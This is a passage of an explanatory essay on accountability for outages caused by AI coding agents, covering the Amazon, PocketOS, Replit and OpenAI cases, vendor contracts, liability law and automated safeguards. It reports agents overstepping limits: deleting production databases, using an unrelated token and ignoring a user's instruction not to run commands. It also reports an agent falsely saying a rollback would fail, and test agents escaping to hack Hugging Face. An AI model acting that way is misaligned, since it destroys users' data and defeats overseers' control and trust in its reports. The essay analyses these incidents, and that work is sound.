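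They do conflict over the other disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon denied that the disruption was in AWS, not that it had occurred.

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

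### The retail-site outages of March 2026

The later dispute was about Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. The Financial Times reported that the site had four high-severity incidents within a week in early March. During the worst one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon said at the time that a software deployment had caused that outage.

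The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages. According to Roytburg's account of its report, the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind the shopping site, acknowledged in a note to staff that Amazon had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

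Amazon disputed most of this. The company said the outages were unrelated and that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that there were no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

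Business Insider then obtained internal documents, summarised by NDTV, in which Treadwell announced 90 days of "controlled friction" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would need two people to review each change to these systems, and would have to record it in an internal approval tool. According to the documents, Amazon Q contributed to an outage on 2 March that showed customers wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. This is probably the incident that Amazon traced to the wiki, although neither account links the two. Another outage, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a production change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

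The two-reviewer rule is consistent with Amazon's denial. According to NDTV's summary, it applies to changes to the most important systems, whether or not an engineer used AI, so Amazon could introduce it without a special rule for AI-assisted work. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the stricter reviews and Amazon's statement that junior engineers do not need senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

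If Amazon's account is right, no agent wrote or deployed anything in the March incidents. An engineer acted on advice from an AI tool, and so had more control than the engineer who let Kiro make changes. How much blame the engineer deserves for following the advice depends on whether they could have known that the wiki was out of date, and Amazon didn't say. But the company owned both the wiki and the tool that read it.

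### What "user error" explains

Amazon's statements do not make clear who the user in "user error" was. In December an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. If that engineer had set up the role, "user error" is a reasonable description. But in a large company the person who sets up a role is often not the person who uses it. If an administrator had given the role too many permissions months earlier, the engineer's error was to use the permissions the company had given them. Amazon has not said who set up the role, or who had expected its permissions to be narrower.

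Amazon's remedies suggest more clearly that the organisation was responsible. It added staff training, but it also required peer review for production access, which restricts every engineer, including those who had never made a mistake. If the problem had been one engineer's carelessness, retraining that engineer would have been enough. In March Amazon said that an engineering team had made an error and that its systems had let the damage spread further than they should have. In that account, an organisational mistake is the reason customers noticed an individual one.

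A company that adds safeguards after an outage is not necessarily admitting fault, though. Companies often add them after one person's carelessness, because a safeguard is more reliable than a promise to be careful. Grigorev turned on deletion protection after an incident that he considered his own fault. Amazon's remedies therefore show that the organisation could have prevented the outages but didn't, without showing that the engineers were blameless.

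Amazon's reply that any tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption is probably true, though incomplete. An engineer with the same role could have typed a delete command, and critics could not then have blamed AI. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made a similar point to TechTarget, saying that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, "AI or not", without peer review.

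This argument defends Kiro but shifts responsibility to Amazon as the employer. If any tool could have deleted the environment, Amazon had also left it open to deletion by an engineer's mistake. The more convincing the argument that AI made no difference, the more the access controls matter, and Amazon is responsible for those.

The reply also leaves out likelihood. A role determines what its holder can delete, but AWS's own security post of April 2026 warned customers that people and agents differ in how likely they are to try. An engineer might well hesitate to fix a live environment by deleting and recreating it, but the agent did not, if the newspaper's sources are right. Managers who let an agent use a role designed for people should have reconsidered the role first.

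Corey Quinn, who works for a consultancy that helps companies reduce their AWS bills, makes the harshest version of this criticism. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says Amazon was cutting staff and mandating AI, then "blaming the humans for not supervising the AI properly". He adds that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg's report that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers weakens that last point, and nobody has published figures on how many reviewers Amazon lost. But Quinn identifies something Amazon would have to explain, since a rule requiring a second reviewer works only if that reviewer has time to read the code.

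### Whether anyone in particular answers

A critic can object that if the organisation answers, perhaps no person will. Amazon's two statements use "we" throughout and do not name anyone who approved the December role or decided that a second approval was unnecessary. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to see what any one of them was responsible for. A company can apologise, pay refunds and add a safeguard while every manager involved keeps making decisions as before. Careless engineers may benefit too, since they can blame the system.

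The worry about careless engineers is the easier one to address, because the company can answer to its customers while the engineer answers to the company. A customer who lost an afternoon's sales has no relationship with the engineer who approved the change, so the customer asks the company to explain. The company can still question the engineer, perhaps in a blameless postmortem, which is an incident review held to find causes without punishing the people who describe them. It can deal with recklessness separately.

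Managers made more of the decisions than anyone else, but they may never have to answer questions from the customer or in the postmortem. Supporters of the organisational view can reply that a company should name in advance the managers who will answer for these decisions. One executive would be responsible for production permissions and, after an outage, would have to explain why a role could delete a live environment without a second approval. Another would be responsible for review staffing and would have to explain how many changes each reviewer handled. Whoever sets an AI adoption target would have to explain what they did to make sure that review kept up.

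Amazon already works this way to some extent. Treadwell put his name to the 90-day programme and told staff that the site's availability had not been good. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* repeats a report that directors and vice presidents responsible for the affected systems had to audit their teams' production changes. These duties fall on particular people, although Amazon imposed them after the outages and only for a limited time. Some regulators go further and can fine a named manager personally.

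An executive can sign things without understanding them, just as an engineer can, and nobody in charge of thousands of access roles will know what each one permits. The executive only needs to know whether someone reviews the roles, which of them can delete production data, and whether agents can use them. Executives can find this out over weeks, with staff to help, while the engineer may have only a few minutes to judge a plan.

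Naming an executive also achieves little if that person has no power over the decision. If the owner of permissions can't refuse a team that asks for administrator access, or the owner of review staffing has no say in layoffs, the company has only found a more senior person to blame. Under Matthias's conditions, responsibility would then belong to whoever controls the budget or can overrule a refusal.

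## The view that tool makers and cloud providers answer for part of it

An employer can decide how much time reviewers get and which permissions an agent may use. But the companies that sell the agent and the cloud service decide what the agent does when a command fails and how quickly the service deletes a database after a request, usually for all their customers at once. Some people therefore think these companies should answer for part of an outage, alongside the employer.

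The size of the vendors' share is hard to determine. Vendors often fix the product after an incident, and a few have admitted that it should never have behaved as it did, but their contracts still leave the customer with almost all of the cost.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he blames two of his vendors for the loss of his database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026.

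Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

The agent needed an API token for that, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

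Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The next morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

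Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### Crane's charges and Railway's answers

Crane accuses Cursor of advertising a safeguard that failed. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop actions "that could alter or destroy production environments", and he had added his own safety rules to the project. He was also paying for the most expensive model, so no one could blame the failure on his choice of a cheaper one. He cites an earlier case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

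Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, conceding some of the charges and disputing others.

| Crane's charge | Railway's account | What Railway did |
|---|---|---|
| One request deleted a volume immediately | Correct; customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but those who used the API did not | Gave API deletions the same 48 hours |
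| Every token had full access to the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup steps did not make the choice obvious | Promised to look again at those steps |
| Backups disappeared with the volume | Railway also kept off-site disaster copies; the deletion made backups look unavailable | Delayed the deletion of backups as well |
| Railway promoted a server for AI agents built on the same permissions | That server uses short-lived tokens, and the customer picks the projects they reach | Described no change |

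The two accounts conflict only about the tokens. Crane writes that Railway did not let customers restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace and a project, and says customers can limit a project token to a single environment. If that is right, Crane could have created a token that reached only staging. But none of those three kinds could be limited to changing domains, as Crane thought his token was. Railway's fourth option allows finer permissions, but it is meant for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

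Crane had the stronger argument on backups. Railway stated in its own documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to a reply in a later thread on Railway's forum, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the company was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both.

The off-site copies saved PocketOS, but customers can't count on them after every mistake. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's education business that had erased its tables from inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for deleted volumes. If the agent had instead logged in to Crane's database and emptied it, he might have been left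 with only the three-month-old backup.

Railway had a reasonable defence of the original design. The agent's request carried a valid token, and customers' scripts and pipelines had long relied on Railway carrying out such requests at once. Those scripts would break if Railway held up valid requests. But Railway already gave website users 48 hours to change their minds, and it extended the delay to the API within days of the incident, so it is hard to argue that the protection was too expensive or too disruptive to offer earlier.

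Abdelwahab also goes further than Amazon did in its statements about Kiro, because he describes a fault in Railway's product. He writes that the easiest way to create a token "produced a token with more access than the work required". Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had taken a destructive action nobody asked for, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane published the reply as a written confession, and most of the news coverage repeated it.

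The agent's reply is weak evidence about why it deleted the volume. A language model writes such an answer as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained a set of rules, a deletion, and a question from a man who had just lost his data. A contrite list of broken rules fits that conversation well, whether or not it describes the computation that led to the deletion. "I guessed" could be accurate, but nobody can establish that from the reply alone.

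Some of the reply can be checked against other evidence, such as the transcript, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that keeps the history of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command, so the agent said it had broken a rule that, as worded, did not cover the deletion. Other rules in Crane's project may have covered it.

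The case against Cursor can be made without a confession, because Cursor described guardrails against destroying production, the agent destroyed it anyway, and the request itself shows how. Crane is right that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems receiving the agent's requests have to do the enforcing.

### Replit's admission

An earlier incident gives a better reason to distrust agents' reports of their own mistakes. In July 2025, as Fortune reported, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that sells an AI coding tool and also hosts what its users build. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

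Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, had improved its rollback system, and was building a mode that would let users plan with the agent without putting their code at risk.

Replit could not blame another vendor, because it supplied both the agent and the database. Masad didn't blame Lemkin either. Experienced engineers normally separate test data from live data, but Replit sells to people who may never have heard of the practice, and it could set up the separation for all of them. In his post, Masad accepted that preventing such deletions was Replit's job and promised Lemkin a refund for the trouble.

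### The reply that PocketOS chose the setup

Many readers thought Crane was blaming everyone except himself. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that users on X argued PocketOS had assigned critical work to a kind of software known to depart from its instructions. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production. Jacobs (2026) also stresses in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS let the agent operate with production-level access.

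If Crane's account is accurate, that is a little unfair. He gave the agent a task in staging, and it reached production using a token he had left accessible. The token had broad permissions, but he believed it worked only for domains.

He had still left the key lying around. A customer named sungkhum asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and one person answered that customers should be fine if they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, although the documentation warned what deleting a volume would do. A nightly copy stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss from three months of bookings to a day's, whoever was at fault for the deletion.

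Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set the agent to run commands without asking him. If he had, he took much the same risk as Alexey Grigorev, who turned off Claude Code's permission requests before losing his course database. If Cursor asked and he agreed, he approved the deletion himself. If he had told Cursor to ask and it didn't, the fault is mostly Cursor's.

The critics have shown that PocketOS deserves a share of the responsibility, but there are also reasons to give the vendors a share. Railway knew that its API deleted volumes immediately, which a customer would learn only by reading the documentation closely or by losing data. Railway could also have protected every customer by changing its API once. Without that change, each customer would have had to discover the danger separately.

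The vendors have good arguments for keeping their share small. A tool maker cannot tell which of a customer's databases is worth millions and which is left over from last week's test, and it has no control over the customer's backups. It also charges perhaps a few dozen dollars a month, which does not cover insurance against any loss a customer might suffer. If the price did include that insurance, customers who keep good backups would be paying for those who don't. These arguments justify limiting what a tool maker owes, but they are less convincing as a reason to owe nothing when a safeguard it advertised fails.

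### What the contracts provide

The contracts contain little about how responsibility is shared. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and compared their terms on ownership, responsibility, data and delegation. Under the terms they found repeatedly, the vendor gives the user whatever rights it has in the code the tool produces, and the user becomes responsible for whether the code is correct, lawful and safe to use.

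Vendors differ in how much liability they leave with users. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform, under terms that took effect the month after Lemkin lost his database. OpenAI promises some business customers protection against claims over its tool's output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

Treude mainly criticizes the contracts for treating an agent's actions as the user's own. That makes sense when a developer reads a suggestion and decides whether to accept it, but less so when an agent carries out twenty steps unattended and the user sees only the result. Amazon took the same approach to Kiro's permissions, treating its AI tools as an extension of the operator.

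Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users responsible for evaluating every suggestion and for all the risks of using it. Unusually, they also include a separate clause for the feature that runs code without manual review. Anyone who turns that feature on is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", and the clause lists system outages first among those risks. The user must also arrange the safeguards, testing and monitoring.

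Farrag and Saber date the current version to 13 August 2026, after the PocketOS incident. The general rule is older. In June 2025, Schneider (2025) noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor had added wording making users bear all the risks of using its suggestions.

Two other widely used tools have similar terms:

- **Claude.** Anthropic defines "Actions" as things that its services do on a user's behalf, including manipulating software and interacting with systems, and makes the user responsible for all of them. Unlike Cursor's clause, this doesn't depend on whether the user turned off review. PocketOS reached Claude through Cursor, so these terms may not have applied to it.
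- **GitHub Copilot.** Under terms in force since April 2026, individual users must review, test and validate the output before they use it. Farrag and Saber point out that this part of the terms never mentions agents, although GitHub sells one that opens pull requests by itself. The terms for large customers, which GitHub replaced in March 2026, contain no such duty to review. They make the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent you create", which is a different thing from the agent GitHub supplies.

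A user's duty to evaluate everything is hard to verify, since Farrag and Saber found nothing in the platforms' documentation that records whether the user did so. Large companies may also have better protection than these terms suggest. For example, if a customer has negotiated a master services agreement with Cursor, that agreement takes precedence over the published terms.

### What a customer could recover

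Two common contract terms determine how much money a customer might get back. A service credit is a discount a cloud provider gives on a later bill when its service was available for less of the month than it promised. A liability cap is the most a company will pay for all of a customer's claims combined, even if the company was at fault.

In an example with invented figures, an online shop has 20 engineers, each with a coding tool that costs $40 a month, and pays its cloud provider $10,000 a month. An agent deletes the shop's database, and the shop is offline for 12 hours. It loses $15,000 in profit an hour, or $180,000, and spends $20,000 on repairs, for a total loss of $200,000.

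Suppose the cloud provider promises 99.9 percent availability. It credits 10 percent of the monthly bill if availability falls below that, and 25 percent if it falls below 99 percent. A 12-hour interruption in a 30-day month of 720 hours leaves availability at about 98.3 percent, so the credit is 25 percent of the $10,000 monthly bill, or $2,500.

The shop will probably not receive even that. These agreements usually exclude outages the customer caused, and the provider can reply that its service worked correctly, because it received a valid request to delete a database and deleted it.

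Suppose the coding tool's maker uses the formula in Cursor's published terms, which cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees from the previous six months. The shop paid 20 × $40 × 6 = $4,800 in that period. The same terms exclude lost profits, so the shop can't claim the $180,000. It can claim only the $20,000 for repairs, which the cap reduces to $4,800. If the shop had let the agent run code without review, the maker would argue that the shop had accepted the whole risk.

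| | Both companies pay the maximum | Both exclusions apply |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Service credit | $2,500 | $0 |
| Payment from the tool maker | $4,800 | $0 |
| Loss left with the shop | $192,700 | $200,000 |

At best, the shop recovers less than 4 percent of its loss. A solo founder who pays $20 a month would have a cap of $120.

A cap also does little to encourage the tool maker to be careful. The maker of the shop's tool owes at most $4,800 whether the outage costs the shop $20,000 or $20 million. It may still fix the product quickly for fear of losing customers, which is probably why Railway and Replit moved so fast. That pressure is strongest when a founder's post goes viral, and most customers who lose a database won't have that kind of audience.

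### Negligence and purely financial loss

A contract binds only the parties to it. As far as anyone has reported, the rental companies that lost their bookings had no agreement with Cursor or Railway, so the liability caps in Cursor's and Railway's contracts would not limit what the rental companies could claim. They would have to rely on the general law, most obviously negligence.

California law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", a rule the state's Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of a recent AI bill. A rental company would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, fell short of ordinary care, and caused the loss by doing so. It would have some evidence for the second point, because Railway had built a 48-hour delay for people who used its website but left it out of the API while encouraging customers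 to connect AI agents.

The first point is harder, because courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. A passer-by injured by a falling crane can sue, but a café that loses a week's trade because the crane blocks the street usually can't. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise create liability to an unlimited number of people, and a mistake that causes an outage at a large cloud provider is a good example. The California Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2019 when it rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove residents from their homes.

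Courts sometimes make an exception to the rule if the parties had a special relationship, for instance because the defendant was doing work specifically intended to benefit the plaintiff. A company could also argue that deleted data is damaged property, so the loss isn't purely financial. Courts have disagreed on this point. A rental company would have a better chance of qualifying for the special-relationship exception against PocketOS, which knew exactly who depended on its software, than against Cursor, which didn't know the company existed. The rental company would also have a contract with PocketOS, which may also cap liability.

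PocketOS would face a different obstacle if it sued its vendors for negligence. Cursor's exclusion of lost profits and its liability cap expressly cover negligence as well as breach of contract. Courts in many places refuse to enforce such limits for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, so PocketOS would need to prove something much worse than a missing confirmation step. Cursor's terms also require users to cover its losses from claims arising from their misuse of the product, so if a rental company sued Cursor, Cursor could try to recover the cost from PocketOS.

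### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has not let defendants argue that an AI system autonomously caused the alleged harm if they "developed, modified, or used" that system. This rule, which Assembly Bill 316 added as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, could apply in lawsuits over outages blamed on AI-written infrastructure code.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban "narrow but targeted" and connects it to the 1979 IBM page about computers and accountability. The first half of that page says a computer can't be held accountable, and AB 316 turns this into a rule of civil procedure under which a defendant cannot blame the computer. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, shows that Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves,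 but the wording is broad enough to cover a deleted database too.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. Someone who sues must still prove negligence or some other legal wrong, and get past the rule on purely financial loss. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and the Civil Code expressly allows them to present evidence of how much of the fault lies with somebody else. A contractual cap on liability is a separate defence, which AB 316 does not affect.

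The ban applies to those who use AI as well as those who make it. Suppose a rental company went to court in California and sued everyone involved in the PocketOS incident. Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built a product around it, and PocketOS used that product, so none of them could escape liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. They could still blame each other. Cursor could point to the token in the file, and PocketOS to the guardrails that Cursor had advertised. Railway did not make or run the agent, so the ban apparently would not apply to it under the wording of the section.

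AB 316 therefore stops everyone from blaming the agent and leaves a court to divide the fault among the companies. That supports holding vendors responsible for part of an outage, but it equally supports holding the customer responsible.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become stricter for software makers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

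The directive expressly treats software as a product. According to a chart by the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, it covers AI systems and software that runs as an online service, but not free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who builds software with Claude Code, compares the new position of an app maker to that of a kettle manufacturer. He adds that, for as long as the maker controls the software, it can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update.

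According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be the responsible maker. That would include a company like Cursor, even when its agent runs on a model from Anthropic.

Most outages will nevertheless fall outside the directive because of the kinds of damage it covers. ActuIA summarises these as harm to people, as opposed to lost money, and the IAPP's chart limits liability to damage that consumers suffer. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, defined damage as death or personal injury, harm to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excluded property and data used exclusively for professional purposes.

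PocketOS could not use these rules to recover its costs, even if it were a European company and had bought its tools after 9 December, because its bookings were business data and its other losses were money and time. A rental company that lost a Saturday's trade would be in the same position. A consumer might be able to claim. If an agent took down a photo storage service and destroyed a family's pictures, the family would have lost private data, and the storage service is itself a product under the new rules. The company running it would have to pay the family, and would have to rely on its contract with the tool maker to recover any of the money.

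Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky reports that, as of 4 December, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for people to prove fault when an AI system harmed them, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Calls to revive it grew after several incidents with AI agents in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one supporter, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal had left. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

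### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit over an outage caused by a coding agent has become public. Crane wrote in April that he had contacted legal counsel, but Railway returned his data two days later, which left him with much less to sue for. The terms also discourage small claims. A Cursor customer would have to sue in one of two Texas counties, could not join a class action, and might win no more than six months' fees.

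The closest cases concern a break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group cites AB 316 in its complaint and argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court order against further break-ins and does not ask for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

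California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. According to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (Farrell, 2026), Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance and wants financial penalties and changes to the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other large AI companies share.

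OpenAI both built and ran those agents, so neither case involves a customer who chose the permissions, left a token in a file or agreed to a cap. A ruling against OpenAI would confirm that a company answers for agents it runs itself. PocketOS, however, was running Cursor's agent on Railway's servers, so a court would still have to decide how to divide the loss among the three companies.

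## The view that automated checks should replace human reading

Some engineers think the other views put too much weight on human approvals, which may take only a minute or two, and would stop requiring most of them. Coding agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them, so these engineers want software to check each change and people to answer for the limits it enforces. An engineer who never saw the agent's firewall edit wouldn't answer for it, but whoever decided that firewall edits could go through unread would have to defend that decision.

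### More changes than anyone can read

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, says one engineer on her team may have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If each of the 50 finished only two changes a day, that engineer would have 100 changes to read and, in an eight-hour day, less than five minutes for each.

In June 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, said coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its platform, up from under 3 percent six months earlier. The figure includes previews, which are working copies of a site at their own addresses for testing, so it doesn't mean that agents made half the changes to live sites. Vercel creates a preview by default whenever someone pushes a commit to a branch other than the production branch. An agent that revises a pull request ten times can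 therefore account for ten deployments before customers see any change.

Automated checks may also cover changes that nobody would have read carefully anyway. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which shows a 31.3 percent rise in changes merged without review. If nobody will read a change, even a crude check is an improvement.

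### Enforced rules and agents that judge

HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, argued in August 2026 that teams designed infrastructure review for a human author working at human speed, whereas an agent can plan, run and retry all night. It therefore wants every change an agent writes to go through one controlled route, where software checks the plan against written rules that the agent cannot skip before anything happens. HashiCorp doesn't count the agent's own tests as a control, because an agent can pass them and still be wrong.

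HashiCorp sells that controlled route as a service called HCP Terraform. The company's version of the argument is fairly cautious, since a person still approves the merge and the apply, and the rules only reduce what that person has to look for. Pulumi, a competitor, has a similar model, according to InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* (2026).

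Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, would hand more on-call work to agents. Engineers on call take turns responding to alerts at any hour. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signals, such as a slight slowdown, until these grow into outages. An agent can look at all of them. Tane wants agents to respond first and page a person only when they are stuck. An agent that finds the cause should write the fix and open a pull request with the evidence attached, and the engineer's "job is to say yes or no".

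Tane wants the same treatment for changes before they merge. An agent would list the ways a change could hurt production, such as locking a database table that customers are using, and test each one against the live system. He is building a product called polylane for this kind of work, so he too has a financial interest in this view.

Tane and HashiCorp propose different kinds of check. A written rule produces the same result for the same plan every time, and anyone can read it in advance, but it covers only the errors its author thought of. An agent may catch an error nobody thought of, but miss the same error the next time.

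Some companies already let agents approve part of their work. At a Vercel event, Arthur Viegers of Cursor said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60 to 70 percent of their low-risk pull requests, while a two-line change to authentication still goes to a person. At LaunchDarkly, one agent writes a repair plan and another either approves it or passes it to a person.

### Five ordinary safeguards

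Policy as code checks planned changes before they are applied. In HCP Terraform, a mandatory rule stops the run if the plan breaks it, while an advisory rule prints a warning and lets the run continue, so it helps only if somebody reads the warning. Both kinds of rule catch errors that are visible in the plan and that someone described beforehand, such as a database open to the whole internet.

Deletion protection is a setting on the resource itself. While it is on, the cloud provider refuses to delete the database, whether the request comes from Terraform, a script or a person using the website. This protects the database even when someone is sincerely mistaken about which database a command will delete. It doesn't stop a command from erasing the rows inside the database.

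Separate accounts for development and production keep a mistake in one from reaching the other. HashiCorp recommends giving each project its own cloud account and issuing the agent credentials for a single run, then revoking them. A command meant for a test database then fails if it names a production one. This works only if the agent cannot get production credentials, and PocketOS failed to prevent that.

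With **gradual rollout and automatic rollback**, a change goes to a few customers first, and the system restores the old version if measurements such as the share of failed checkouts get worse. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to deploy a change everywhere. Stripe, a payments company, deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, though it hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

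Releasing a change in stages, with automatic reversal, is the only one of the five checks that can limit an outage nobody foresaw. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers online and a change breaks checkout. If the change reaches everyone and lasts an hour, customers lose a total of 600,000 minutes of service. If it reaches 5 percent of them and the software reverses it after ten minutes, they lose 5,000. This works only for changes that a team can divide and reverse. A company with a single production database, for example, can't test deleting it on 5 percent of customers first.

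**Independent backups** are copies that someone with the credentials to delete the database cannot delete, usually because they are in another account or with another provider. They limit the loss to whatever changed since the last copy, which for a nightly backup is at most a day's data, provided somebody has checked that the copy can be restored. They don't prevent the outage itself.

The errors described so far would have met these safeguards as follows:

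| Error | Policy as code | Deletion protection | Separate accounts | Gradual rollout | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firewall rule opens a database to the internet | Stops it, if a rule covers it | No help | No help | No help, because nothing fails | No help |
| A firewall edit cuts checkout off from its database | Stops it, if a rule covers it | No help | No help | Limits it | No help |
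| Grigorev's agent destroys the course platform | Stops it, if the run goes through the check | Saves the database | Stops it, if the agent has only the new project's credentials | No help | Restores the data |
| An agent deletes the PocketOS volume | No help, because there was no Terraform plan | Stops it | Stops it, if no production token is in reach | No help | Restores the data |

The open database is the worst case for this view. The service keeps working and no measurement gets worse, so automated checks catch the problem only if someone wrote the right rule.

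### A rule against deleting databases

Terraform can export a plan in a structured form that lists each object, its type and the actions planned for it. A simple mandatory rule might reject any plan that lists "delete" among the actions for a database.

An automated check that looks for databases among the objects to be destroyed would have caught the command that removed Alexey Grigorev's course platform, if he had run it through one. A tired reader might skim a long list and miss the database, but software finds it anywhere in the list.

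The rule also catches a less obvious error. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to encrypt the storage of an existing AWS database, and the agent changes one setting from "false" to "true". AWS can't encrypt that storage in place, so Terraform plans to destroy the database and create an empty, encrypted one. An engineer who reads only the code sees a sensible edit, but the rule rejects the plan because its actions include "delete".

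An automated check that rejects any plan that deletes a database will also reject some harmless plans, such as one that retires an old test database. Someone then has to read the plan and allow an exception. If a company runs 500 plans a week and two of them delete a database, a person reads two plans instead of 500 and can spend half an hour on each. The best argument for automated checks is probably that they save human attention for the few changes that need it.

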